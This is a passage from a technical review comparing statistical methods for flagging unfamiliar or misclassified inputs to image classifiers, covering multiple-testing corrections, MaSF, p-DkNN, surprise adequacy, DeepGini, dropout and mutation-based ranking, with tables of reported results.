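| 3 | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.0131 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.0175 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0219 |

Bonferroni doesn't flag the input, because the smallest p-value is above 0.010. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule sorts the p-values and compares the $i$-th smallest with $0.05\,i/5$. It flags the input, because 0.018 is below 0.020 and 0.028 is below 0.030. The idea is that three fairly small p-values together are stronger evidence than one. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction divides these limits by $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 \approx 2.28$ and doesn't flag the input.

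The Simes test is the Benjamini-Hochberg rule expressed as a single p-value. It multiplies the $i$-th smallest p-value by $m/i$ and takes the lowest result, which here is $0.018 \times 5/2 = 0.045$.

Fisher's test instead combines the p-values from all layers with the formula $-2\sum \ln p_i$. In this example the sum is 27.8, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.002 if the five tests are independent. Fisher's test is best when many tests each give some evidence, while the Simes test is better when only a few tests give strong evidence.

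### Why dependence matters

The corrections give different results for this input because they are based on different assumptions about how the tests are related. Layers of one network are not independent, since they all process the same image and each layer works on the output of earlier ones.

Under some kinds of dependence between layers, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule flags more than 5% of normal images. With two layers, its limits are 0.025 and 0.05. Suppose that 2.5% of normal images have a p-value below 0.025 only in layer A, and another 2.5% only in layer B. A further 2.5% have p-values between 0.025 and 0.05 in both layers. Each layer alone has the correct 5% of its p-values at or below 0.05, but the rule flags all three groups, or 7.5% of normal images. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction would divide the limits by 1.5, which keeps the rate at or below 5% under any dependence. Bonferroni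 is also safe under any dependence, because five tests that each flag 1% of normal images can't flag more than 5% in total.

That arrangement is rather artificial. It seems more likely that an image unusual in one layer tends to be unusual in others too, in which case the Benjamini-Hochberg rule is usually safe. Fisher's test fails under this kind of dependence because it counts the same evidence repeatedly. If all five layers always gave identical p-values, its standard 5% threshold would flag 16% of normal inputs.

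Engineers can also avoid the problem by treating the combined result as a new score, computing it for every calibration image, and deriving a conformal p-value from those results. Any dependence between layers affects the calibration images in the same way as the new input, so the false alarm rate is correct even if engineers don't know how the layers are related.

### Testing channels, then layers

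Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, use this approach in a detector called MaSF (for max, Simes and Fisher). It works on the channels, or feature maps, of each convolutional layer and processes an image as follows:

1. It takes the highest activation in each channel and compares it with the values for training images of the predicted class. Unusually low values count as well as unusually high ones. This gives one p-value per channel.
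2. It combines the channels of each layer with the Simes test.
3. It combines the layers with Fisher's formula.
4. It compares the result with the results for held-out images of the predicted class, which gives the final p-value.

Haroush and colleagues tested MaSF on 18 combinations of network, normal data and unfamiliar data, with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal test images. MaSF detected 96.4% of unfamiliar images on average and 83.7% in its worst case. The best rival, GRAM, detected 94.9% on average and 80.4% at worst. GRAM compares correlations between channels with their range in the training data. Thresholding the network's highest output probability detected only 46.7% on average. MaSF's high detection rate depended on combining layers, since its best single-layer version detected 64.7%.

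The lead over GRAM is less certain. Haroush and colleagues chose this arrangement of tests because it did best out of eight on the same benchmark. Using the Simes test for layers and Fisher's for channels, for example, gave 90.1%.

For comparability with earlier work, the main benchmark also used training images in the last step, which voids the guarantee about false alarms. A separate experiment used 800 held-out images per class for calibration, and the resulting p-values matched the theory. Across 12 combinations, MaSF detected an average of 98.1% of unfamiliar images, the same as with the original procedure.

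MaSF is weak at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the normal ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar photographs of different classes. With one as the normal data and the other as the unfamiliar data, a detector using the highest output probability caught 27.6% of the unfamiliar images on average. MaSF caught 17.3% with 5% of the weight on the final layer, and 23.2% with 25%. Haroush and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to basic features that both datasets share, so including those layers mostly adds noise. MaSF could have the same difficulty with natural errors, since a misclassified test image comes from the same source as the training data.

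### Testing which class is nearest

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) reverses the null hypothesis. The method abstains by default and classifies an input only if the p-value is small. A false rejection therefore means that the method classified an input on which it should have abstained.

In each layer, p-DkNN finds the $k$ labelled validation images whose activation traces are nearest to that of the new input. It then uses an analysis of variance (a test for whether several groups have the same mean) to check whether some classes are nearer than others on average. If so, it compares the classes in pairs, using t-tests to check whether the input is significantly nearer to one class than to the other. It corrects the resulting p-values for the number of tests and combines them across layers, then across competing classes.

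The method combines p-values by doubling their average, which is valid under any dependence between them but very cautious. In the five-layer example, the average is 0.172, so the combined p-value is 0.344 even though three of the five p-values are small. If the lowest combined p-value is below the chosen limit, the method returns the class with the largest standardised difference in distance. It still abstains if the input lies too far outside the region that the validation images of that class occupy.

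An experiment with three artificial clusters of points shows why p-DkNN needs the distance check. With every method set to accept 96.5% of normal points, p-DkNN refused all points placed far beyond one of the clusters, whereas the method based on the network's own confidence accepted all of them. All of p-DkNN's refusals came from the distance check, because the points were clearly nearer to one class than to the others and the t-tests therefore gave no reason to abstain. For points in the gap between the clusters, inconclusive p-values caused 53% of the refusals and distance caused 47%. In Li, Chen and colleagues' terms for misclassified inputs, the t-tests detect ambiguity and the distance check detects atypicality.

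The results on images are mixed. The main comparison covers four datasets, each with two kinds of unfamiliar images. Each method's threshold was set to accept about the same share of normal images. p-DkNN accepted the fewest unfamiliar images in three of the eight cases, plain confidence in three, and DkNN, an older nearest-neighbour method, in two. For a network trained on clothing, p-DkNN accepted 16.1% of handwritten digits, compared with 74.8% for plain confidence. For a network trained on digits, p-DkNN accepted 17.0% of clothing images, compared with 6.8% for plain confidence.

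The same experiment also gives some evidence about natural errors, because a method that refuses more errors will be more accurate on the inputs it accepts:

| Normal images | Plain confidence | DkNN | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 94.5% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.9% | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 92.8% | 97.9% | 97.0% |

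On three datasets, the tests gave practically no benefit compared with confidence. The nearest-neighbour methods did better on traffic signs, but they also assign the label, so the gain may come from correcting errors rather than rejecting them. The older DkNN did slightly better still, so the formal tests don't explain the improvement.

The strict version of p-DkNN can refuse 10% of normal MNIST images, even though the network classifies about 99% of them correctly. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore relax it by giving deeper layers more weight. The t-tests also assume that the distances are random samples, which is doubtful for the $k$ smallest distances to a single point. The limit on the p-value is probably best treated as a setting to tune, as Dziedzic and colleagues do in the comparison.

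### Combining different kinds of scores

Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2023), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Detection via Multiple Testing*, combine scores that have no natural common scale. To illustrate the difficulty, they use two independent scores, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for normal inputs. If an abnormal input raises one score by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the sum stays the same, so a test on it detects 5% of abnormal inputs, no better than chance. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule detects about 17%. If both scores rise by 1, the sum does better, detecting 41% compared with 32%. Testing the scores separately is therefore safer when one doesn't know what abnormal inputs will look like.

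The procedure computes a conformal p-value for each of $K$ scores, sorts them and flags the input if, for any $i$, the $i$-th smallest satisfies

$$\hat Q^{(i)} \leq \frac{\alpha\, i}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\sum_{j=1}^{K} 1/j}$$

The sum is the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which is needed because the scores may depend on each other in any way. The factor $1+\epsilon$ protects against an unlucky calibration set. If the set is large enough, the false alarm rate for that particular set, not only the average over sets, stays below $\alpha$ with a high probability that the user chooses. With $\epsilon = 1$, the limits are half those in the last column of the five-layer table.

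The preprint version, *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), describes experiments with three kinds of scores: Mahalanobis distances from several layers, the Gram scores that GRAM uses, and an energy score computed from the network's outputs. For a DenseNet network trained on CIFAR-10, the detection rates at a false alarm rate of 10% were:

| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis, one layer | Mahalanobis, four layers combined | Energy | All nine scores combined |
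|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 93.0% | 93.2% | 42.4% | 94.6% |
| ImageNet | 82.8% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 97.2% |
| LSUN | 84.1% | 96.4% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| iSUN | 83.2% | 95.3% | 95.1% | 96.3% |

The energy score is excellent on three datasets and fails on house numbers, while the combination works on all four. Most of the gain over a single Mahalanobis distance comes from using more layers. Adding scores doesn't always help, though. Without the Gram scores, the combination did slightly better on three of the four datasets. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the Gram score alone detected 77.9% of house numbers, but combining it with Mahalanobis distances reduced this to 70.8%. Every additional test lowers the limits for all the others, so adding a test that contributes no evidence makes detection harder.

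The choice of correction mattered less than the choice of scores. A Bonferroni version of the procedure was at most 3.5 percentage points worse across the 16 comparisons. A rule that flags an input when at least half of the scores exceed their thresholds detected only 83.3% of house numbers with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, compared with 94.6% for the original procedure. Abnormal inputs often exceed the thresholds for only a few scores, so a majority vote misses them.

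The calibration set was 5,000 images from the training data, and the class centres came from the other 45,000. However, the networks had already been trained, probably on data that included the calibration images. If so, the guarantee doesn't strictly apply, although the measured false alarm rates stayed within the bound.

### One test on each of many inputs

Testing a large batch of unlabelled images may raise a different multiple testing problem, in which a single score is applied to thousands of inputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are abnormal. Flagging every image with a p-value of at most 0.05 would wrongly flag about 495 of the 9,900 normal images, far more than the number of abnormal ones.

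A useful quantity to control here is the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged images that are normal. The Benjamini-Hochberg rule was designed to control it. To keep the rate at 10%, the rule finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.1\,i/10{,}000$, then flags that image and all those with smaller p-values. It can flag 100 images only if the hundredth smallest p-value is at most 0.001. With $n$ calibration images, a conformal p-value can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so this takes at least 999 calibration images.

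The p-values of different images are dependent because they share a calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every new image gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg rule still controls the false discovery rate on average over calibration sets. However, the dependence does invalidate Fisher's test for whether a batch contains any abnormal input. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, its nominal 5% false alarm rate rises to 20.5%.

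That proof doesn't apply to several scores for one input. Magesh and colleagues use the more cautious correction because those p-values are also dependent through the input itself. The two error rates also differ, since a 5% false alarm rate limits the share of normal images that a detector flags, while a 5% false discovery rate limits the share of alarms that are false.

Recent work has focused on the problem with many inputs. *A Provable Decision Rule for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2024) introduced a generalised Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for deciding which inputs to flag. The procedure sorts the p-values of the whole batch, so it doesn't suit a car that must react to each image as it arrives. *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by the same researchers in 2025, introduced an algorithm called g-LOND that controls the false discovery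 rate for inputs arriving in a stream. Both papers leave the choice of score open, so surprise adequacy could serve as the score.

### Surprise adequacy as an input score

None of the four detectors (MaSF, p-DkNN, the procedure of Magesh and colleagues, and the layer-wise method of Li, Li and colleagues) was compared with surprise adequacy (SA) in its experiments, and none used LSA or DSA as an input, so there is no direct evidence about which approach finds more corner cases. But several of the experiments used activation distances similar enough to SA to give a good idea of what combining the two approaches could do.

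The variant of MaSF closest to surprise adequacy replaces the channel tests with a Mahalanobis distance in each layer. When Haroush and colleagues fitted this distance separately to each class's training traces, the result was essentially MDSA computed from the average activation of each channel. This version detected 74.2% of unfamiliar images on average, but none in the three cases with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, probably too few to estimate the covariance in layers with hundreds of channels. Using a random quarter of the channels raised the average to 87.5%. The established Mahalanobis detector, which combines layers with learned weights and also alters the input, reached 83.9%.

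Li, Li and colleagues used the distance to the 50th nearest training image, which resembles the numerator of DSA but is much less sensitive to a single very similar training image. On CIFAR-10, using the last layer alone let 24.09% of unfamiliar images pass as normal, and combining the layers with Fisher's test reduced this to 7.47%. Both figures were measured with about 95% of normal images passing. The comparison doesn't show that Fisher's standard threshold would achieve that rate, and with correlated layers it probably wouldn't.

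The main advantage of combining tests for surprise adequacy is that engineers wouldn't have to choose one layer in advance. For example, a combined test could flag the Carlini and Wagner attack on MNIST because LSA detects it in an early layer, even though the attacked images have low surprise in the last hidden layer. Using a two-sided p-value, as MaSF does for channels, could also flag very low surprise, but it would make the test less sensitive to high surprise.

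Finding natural errors would require a different null hypothesis from the usual one. A misclassified digit from the MNIST test set comes from the same distribution as the calibration digits, so a test for unfamiliar data should accept it. MaSF partly avoids this problem by testing whether the image belongs to the distribution of its predicted class, which is false for a 4 that the network labels as a 9. Haroush and colleagues show that the share of familiar images this test flags is at most the network's error rate plus $\alpha$ times its accuracy. For a network with 95% accuracy and $\alpha = 5\%$, the bound is 9.75%. The excess over 5% allows for misclassified images, which are what someone looking for corner cases wants to find, although Haroush and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the test.

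Engineers could also calibrate only on images that the network classifies correctly. The null hypothesis would then be that the new image resembles a correctly classified one, and the false alarm rate would apply to correct predictions. Engineers would need true labels for the calibration images, perhaps a thousand labels, but not for the inputs under test.

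## Ranking unlabelled inputs: mutation, surprise and plain confidence compared

A tester with 10,000 unlabelled images and money for 500 labels needs to rank the images so that the network's errors come early. Surprise adequacy (SA), label change rates and the network's own output probabilities can each be used for this ranking. The papers that introduced these scores often report AUROC values, but comparing those values with each other is mostly a mistake.

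### Why AUROC values from separate papers don't line up

Experiments differ in which inputs they count as targets and which as normal, even on the same dataset. The table shows how three experiments treat unaltered digits that the network gets wrong and altered digits that it still gets right. The third experiment is from *RAID* (Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz, 2020), which compared a mutation detector directly with SA.

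| Experiment | Unaltered, misclassified | Altered, correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, finding errors | Target | Normal |
| Weiss and colleagues (2021), finding altered images | Normal | Target |
| Eniser and colleagues, finding successful attacks | Left out | Left out |

Ranking every misclassified unaltered image at the top would help a score in the first experiment, hurt it in the second and make no difference in the third. Leaving images out also makes the task easier. On CIFAR-10, Eniser and colleagues removed the unaltered test images that the network misclassified, which left about 3,590 of 5,000 as the normal group. The removed images are probably the most likely to cause false alarms, because they tend to be unusual or close to a class boundary.

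A comparison can show which method ranks inputs better only if it runs the methods on the same network and the same images. Several comparisons do this, but they use different measures.

### Measuring an order

The standard measure for ranking is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD). For $n$ inputs with $k$ errors, where $o_i$ is the position of the $i$-th error in the order, it is

$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} o_i}{kn} + \frac{1}{2n}$$

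Suppose ten images include three errors, and a method ranks those errors first, second and fifth. The APFD is $1 - 8/30 + 1/20 \approx 0.783$. A random order gives 0.5 on average. A perfect order gives only 0.85 here, because three errors can't all come first.

That ceiling matters when comparing APFDs across datasets. If $r$ is the share of errors, the APFD equals $r/2 + (1-r) \times \mathrm{AUROC}$, where the AUROC treats errors as targets and correct classifications as normal. In the example, an error comes before a correctly classified image in 19 of 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.905, and $0.15 + 0.7 \times 0.905$ is again 0.783. A network that gets 31% of its test images wrong can't have an APFD above 0.845. Some papers rescale the APFD so that the best possible order scores 1, which turns it into the AUROC.

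### DeepGini and the top probability

The simplest way to rank inputs by confidence is to look at the highest output probability and put the lowest values first. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, use all the probabilities instead:

$$\xi(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the output probability of class $i$, and $N$ is the number of classes. If someone drew two class labels at random according to these probabilities, $\xi$ would be the chance that the two labels differ. Two of Feng and colleagues' examples with three classes are:

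- Probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) give $1 - 0.01 - 0.01 - 0.64 = 0.34$.
- Probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) give $1 - 0.16 - 0.16 - 0.04 = 0.64$, so a person should label this input first.

The top probability would put these two inputs in the same order. The two scores can rank inputs differently only when the remaining probability is spread differently over the other classes. DeepGini gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) a score of 0.56 and (0.5, 0.5, 0) a score of 0.50, so it ranks the first input higher, whereas the top probability ranks the second higher. With only two classes, the rankings are always the same, because both scores then depend only on the top probability.

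Feng and colleagues tested DeepGini on eight networks and four image datasets. For a small network on the 10,000 MNIST test images, DeepGini's rescaled APFD was 0.984, compared with 0.658 for both LSA and DSA. The LSA and DSA scores don't show how well surprise values themselves rank images, because the comparison used surprise coverage, which first picks images that reach new buckets of surprise values. With DSA, 531 images were enough to reach every bucket that the test set could reach. Coverage doesn't distinguish between the other 9,469, so their order was essentially arbitrary.

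A tester looking for errors would more naturally put the inputs with the highest surprise first. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella tried both this ordering and ranking by coverage. On ordinary MNIST images, ranking by DSA coverage gave an APFD of roughly 65%, close to Feng and colleagues' figure, while sorting by the DSA values themselves gave 92.5%. Most of DSA's apparent weakness in the earlier experiment came from ranking by coverage.

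### Surprise against confidence on eight test sets

Ranking inputs by surprise still didn't beat ranking them by confidence. Weiss and Tonella compared 39 ranking methods, none of which used permanently mutated networks. Of these, 24 were based on neuron coverage (which counts how many neurons an input activates), ten on surprise and five on output uncertainty. The researchers trained 100 networks for each of four datasets: MNIST, clothing images, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews, which a small language model classifies as positive or negative.

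Each dataset had an ordinary test set and a mixed one, in which half of the inputs were ordinary and half were corrupted. The corruptions imitate realistic problems, such as blur in images or wrong autocorrections in text. The average APFD values, in percent, were:

| Test set | Top probability | DeepGini | Dropout | DSA | MDSA | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.2 | 98.2 | 97.4 | 92.5 | 89.9 | 87.5 |
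| MNIST, mixed | 88.1 | 87.8 | 90.6 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 65.1 |
| Clothing, ordinary | 86.4 | 86.4 | 83.7 | 76.7 | 64.3 | 61.0 |
| Clothing, mixed | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 70.8 | 70.9 | – | 61.2 | 56.1 | 49.8 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 68.8 | 68.9 | – | 57.9 | 53.0 | 47.3 |
| IMDB, ordinary | 73.5 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 |
| IMDB, mixed | 68.9 | 68.9 | 56.6 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 56.1 |

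DSA was the best form of surprise on every test set, but it trailed the top probability on all of them, by between 0.8 and 18.4 percentage points. DeepGini and the top probability were almost identical, and on IMDB they had to be, since the reviews have only two classes. Weiss and Tonella also tested the differences for statistical significance, using a Bonferroni correction that multiplied each p-value by 741, the number of pairs among 39 methods. The confidence scores' lead over surprise remained significant, but DeepGini and the top probability did not differ significantly.

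The APFD values for CIFAR-10 are low partly because these networks got about 31% of the ordinary images wrong, which limits the highest possible APFD. An APFD of 70.9% therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.80, assuming that Weiss and Tonella did not rescale the values. DSA had an AUROC of about 0.66, and LSA was no better than a random order. On ordinary MNIST images, the AUROC was about 0.99 for the top probability and 0.93 for DSA.

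### Does surprise do better on unfamiliar inputs?

Advocates of surprise adequacy can reply that ordinary test images are a poor test of its benefits. A network can be confident about an input unlike anything in its training data, and surprise should reveal this.

The results on the mixed test sets only partly support this argument. Moving from the ordinary sets to the mixed ones narrowed the gap between DSA and the top probability from 9.7 to 0.8 points on clothing and from 7.3 to 3.7 on film reviews. But it widened the gap from 5.7 to 18.4 on MNIST and from 9.6 to 10.9 on CIFAR-10.

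The likely reason is that networks often classify unfamiliar inputs correctly. Judging from the accuracies that Weiss and Tonella report for the ordinary and mixed sets, the MNIST networks still recognised about 88% of the corrupted digits. A surprise score ranks many of these digits near the top, so a person who labels them will mostly confirm correct answers. The clothing networks recognised only about 54% of the corrupted images, so a sign of corruption was also a fairly good sign of error. This explanation fits the film reviews less well, since the networks classified roughly three quarters of the corrupted ones correctly.

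Surprise is more useful for inputs that have no correct class. In the earlier experiment with ambiguous digits, DSA was much better than the entropy of the output probabilities at picking out pictures of clothing. An unusual trace is sufficient reason to reject a picture of a shoe, because it is not a digit, but a blurred 4 is still a 4 even though every pixel may be unusual. A tester who expects inputs with no correct class has a good reason to compute surprise, but should probably use it as a separate warning rather than a replacement for the confidence ranking.

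### Dropout uncertainty against surprise

The dropout column covers the method in Weiss and Tonella's study that is closest to mutation. They ran each input 200 times with random neurons switched off and ranked inputs by how little the labels agreed. This did better than the top probability on the mixed MNIST and clothing sets, but worse on the ordinary ones. On film reviews it did much worse than both the top probability and DSA. There are no dropout figures for CIFAR-10. Perturbing the network can evidently improve on plain confidence for corrupted images, but it gained at most 2.5 points there and lost 13 on ordinary film reviews.

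*Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* compares dropout uncertainty and surprise more closely. Ma, Papadakis and colleagues used eight networks: three for MNIST, three for clothing images and two for CIFAR-10. They ran each input 50 times with dropout and computed two main scores. The first is the variance of the output probabilities, averaged over the classes. The second measures how far the 50 predicted labels are from an even split across the classes. This second score is much like a label change rate, except that dropout changes the network temporarily, so no mutants are stored.

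Their measure was Kendall's correlation between each score and whether the network was wrong:

| Network | Top probability | Dropout votes | Dropout variance | DSA | LSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.280 | 0.356 | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.140 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.116 |
| MNIST, wide LeNet | 0.099 | 0.277 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.077 |
| Clothing, fully connected | 0.352 | 0.411 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.041 |
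| Clothing, LeNet | 0.337 | 0.305 | 0.278 | 0.306 | 0.154 |
| Clothing, wide LeNet | 0.313 | 0.416 | 0.290 | 0.294 | 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG10 | 0.365 | 0.340 | 0.282 | 0.266 | 0.196 |
| CIFAR-10, NetInNet | 0.339 | 0.437 | 0.334 | 0.321 | 0.208 |

Dropout variance and DSA are nearly tied, each ahead on some networks. The top probability is ahead of DSA on all eight networks, and the dropout votes are ahead of every other score on five. Ma and colleagues conclude that the top probability and the dropout votes correlate with errors up to three times as strongly as the other scores.

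That conclusion is misleading, because Kendall's correlation can be well below 1 even for a perfect ranking when one of the two variables is only "right" or "wrong". Suppose ten images include one error, and one method gives all ten different scores, with the error on top. The ranking is perfect, but the usual form of the correlation is only 0.45. A second method also puts the error on top but gives the other nine images the same score. Its correlation is 1, although it finds the error no sooner. The formula leaves pairs with equal scores out of the highest possible total, so a method with many ties looks better.

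A score without ties can have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{2r(1-r)}$. The wide LeNet gets 0.43% of MNIST images wrong, which gives a limit of 0.093. DSA's correlation of 0.090 is therefore close to the maximum and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99. The dropout votes exceed the limit, at 0.277, only because thousands of digits get all 50 votes for the same class and so have identical scores. At least on this network, these ties explain the votes' threefold advantage over DSA. The top probability also exceeds the limit on all three MNIST networks, probably because many of its values round to exactly 1.

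Ties should matter less for dropout variance, DSA and LSA, so their correlations can be converted into approximate AUROC values. Across the eight networks, these values average 0.91 for both DSA and dropout variance, while LSA ranges from 0.92 on one of the MNIST networks to 0.55 on one of the clothing networks. These figures suggest that dropout variance and DSA rank ordinary errors about equally well. Weiss and Tonella's study is the best evidence that the top probability beats both, because ties don't raise APFD in the same way.

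### How much the implementation matters

The first version of *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, from April 2019, found almost no correlation between DSA and errors. The absolute Kendall correlation was 0.006 on a ten-layer CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy. In the later version, which used a network of almost the same accuracy, it was 0.266. The correlation between dropout variance and errors hardly changed, at 0.302 in the first version and 0.282 in the later one.

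Between the two versions, Ma and colleagues replaced their own surprise code with the code that Kim and colleagues had published. They also switched to the original DSA formula from one that measures both distances from the new input. The formula alone probably doesn't explain the change in DSA's results, since Ouyang and colleagues' first variant also measures both distances from the new input and usually did at least as well as the original. A fault in the early code or a poor choice of neurons seems more likely. The change in DSA between the two versions was larger than most differences between methods in the final table.

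DSA results for ordinary MNIST errors also vary between papers that agree on what counts as a target. The AUROC was 0.976 for the last layer in Ouyang and colleagues' study, about 0.93 in Weiss and Tonella's study and between 0.96 and 0.99 on Ma and colleagues' three networks. This variation makes it hard to tell whether Ouyang and colleagues' best variant, with an AUROC of 0.997, beats plain confidence. The top probability reached 0.986 in Weiss and Tonella's study, which is only 0.011 lower, and DSA varies by much more than that from one network to another. The comparison would need both scores on the same network.

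### Mutation against surprise

*RAID* directly compares mutation and surprise, although for attacks and not for natural errors. Eniser and colleagues used the two network designs from Kim and colleagues' original SA experiments, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Their mutation baseline is Wang, Dong and colleagues' label change rate, measured by default over 500 mutants made by activation inverse. They ranked images directly by this rate because the sequential test gives a lower AUROC.

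RAID is also the name of their own detector, which learns from examples of normal and attacked images. It discards the half of the neurons whose average activation differs least between the two groups, then trains a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) on the activations of 64 randomly chosen remaining neurons. Like surprise adequacy, it uses activation traces, but it learns which values are suspicious instead of measuring distances.

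On CIFAR-10, the reported results and differences imply these AUROC values:

| Attack | Label change rate | LSA and DSA | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | 0.97 | Both below 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | Both below 0.89 | 0.89 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | Both below 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.91 | Both below 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.12 | Both 1.00 | 1.00 |

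Mutation beat both forms of surprise on the first three attacks but failed completely on the last one, projected gradient descent. Like version B of the basic iterative method, this attack keeps altering the image after the label has changed, so the network often gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.99. The attacked images were therefore usually more stable under mutation than normal ones. Treating stability as suspicious would score 0.88 on this attack but miss the other four. On MNIST, the label change rate scored from 0.27 to 0.99 across the attacks, while DSA never fell below 0.92 or LSA below 0.93.

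Eniser and colleagues also ran the Carlini and Wagner attack until the wrong class had a probability of at least 0.95. This reversed the order of mutation and surprise on CIFAR-10, where DSA did slightly better than RAID, and RAID did better than the label change rate.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to mutation. The SA detectors learned from examples of all six attacks in the experiment, and Eniser and colleagues picked the best layer for each attack, which they acknowledge is a significant advantage. The label change rate used no training. But training alone wouldn't let a single cut-off on the label change rate catch both the unusually unstable images and the unusually stable ones. Surprise isn't reliable either, even with this help, since DSA's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was as low as 0.64.

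### Does mutation add anything to confidence?

The main argument for mutation is that it can find a network's confident errors. Output probabilities come from one fixed set of weights, so if those weights are wrong, the probabilities may be too. Comparing many slightly different networks should show which answers depend on chance in one training run.

The attack results suggest that this rarely works for the most confident errors. Kalita and Singh also used projected gradient descent, and the top probability did worse than chance on it. So the label change rate and confidence failed on the same kind of image for the same reason. Mutation did best on attacks such as DeepFool and the ordinary Carlini and Wagner attack, which stop close to the class boundary, where the top probability is also low. *RAID* has no confidence baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether using 500 mutants found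 anything that checking the probabilities once would have missed.

Weiss and Tonella object to adversarial images in ranking experiments for a related reason. Most attacks make the smallest change that gives a wrong answer, so the correct class keeps a fairly high probability and DeepGini finds the image easily. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, DeepGini had an APFD above 98% on MNIST images that included attacks. With realistic corruptions, its APFD was more than ten points lower. Minimal-change attacks also inflate the results for mutation, because both scores respond to closeness to the decision boundary.

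Ma and colleagues tested this region in more detail by attacking 600 images step by step and keeping the image from each step. The network still classified most of these images correctly. A good score has to separate the last correct image from the first wrong one, which may look almost identical. With the Carlini and Wagner attack, the average Kendall correlation over the eight networks was 0.52 for the top probability, 0.38 for DSA, 0.27 for LSA and 0.25 for dropout variance. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for dropout was only 0.06 on one network and 0.11 on the other. So random changes to a network aren't always better than surprise near a boundary, and confidence was better than both.

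A fairer test of mutation would compare inputs with about the same top probability and check whether the misclassified ones change label more often. Kalita and Singh did this with altered inputs and found almost no difference on clean images. Repeating the test with mutants would settle much of the argument. Mutation might show some benefit when the data has shifted, since dropout raised the APFD on corrupted digits from 88.1% to 90.6%.

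### Learning how to combine mutation results

A single count of label changes also throws away most of what the mutants produce. The tool PRIMA, which its developers introduced in *Prioritizing Test Inputs for Deep Neural Networks via Mutation Analysis* in 2021, tries to use more of it. It ranks inputs in four steps:

1. It makes mutants of the network and altered copies of each input.
2. It runs the input through the mutants, and runs the altered copies through the original network.
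3. It turns the changes in the outputs into a list of features for each input.
4. A ranking model, which has learned from labelled examples how these features relate to errors, puts the inputs in order.

Suppose an image keeps its label in all the mutants but gets a different one whenever it is slightly blurred. A label change rate over mutants would rank this image as safe. A ranking model can learn that sensitivity to blur is a warning sign even when the mutants all give the same label. It can also learn that two kinds of mutation give much the same information, or that one of them is mostly noise. It could even learn to treat unusual stability as a warning sign, which a label change rate can't do.

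PRIMA needs labelled errors to learn from, while confidence and surprise scores don't, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. On a network with 99.17% accuracy, 1,000 labelled test images contain only about eight errors. The training set usually doesn't help much, because a good network gets nearly all of its training images right. A tester with enough labelled errors could also train a ranking model on the top probability, DSA and LSA together. A fair comparison would therefore give the other methods the same labels. Otherwise, part of any advantage PRIMA has over DeepGini may come from the labels rather than the mutants.

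A learned ranking can also fail when the new inputs differ from the labelled ones. Eniser and colleagues trained RAID, a detector that learns from activations, only on attacks that limit the change in each pixel. Its AUROC on attacks that limit the total size of the change was then 0.67 on MNIST and 0.54 on CIFAR-10. When they trained it on all the attacks, the figures were 0.97 and 0.89. Stability features may carry over better than raw activations, since they have the same meaning for every input. But the RAID result is a good reason to test any learned ranking on kinds of error missing from its training examples.

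### Choosing inputs for retraining

Surprise does better when the purpose of the labels is to improve the network. An input can be worth adding to the training data because the training data contains little like it, even if the network happens to get it right. Weiss and Tonella used each method to choose a fifth of the ordinary inputs available for retraining, or the same number of inputs from the mixed set. They then compared the retrained networks with networks retrained on a random choice. The extra accuracy, in percentage points, was:

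| Test set | Top probability | DeepGini | Dropout | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mixed | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| Clothing, mixed | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 0.42 | 0.57 | – | 0.38 |
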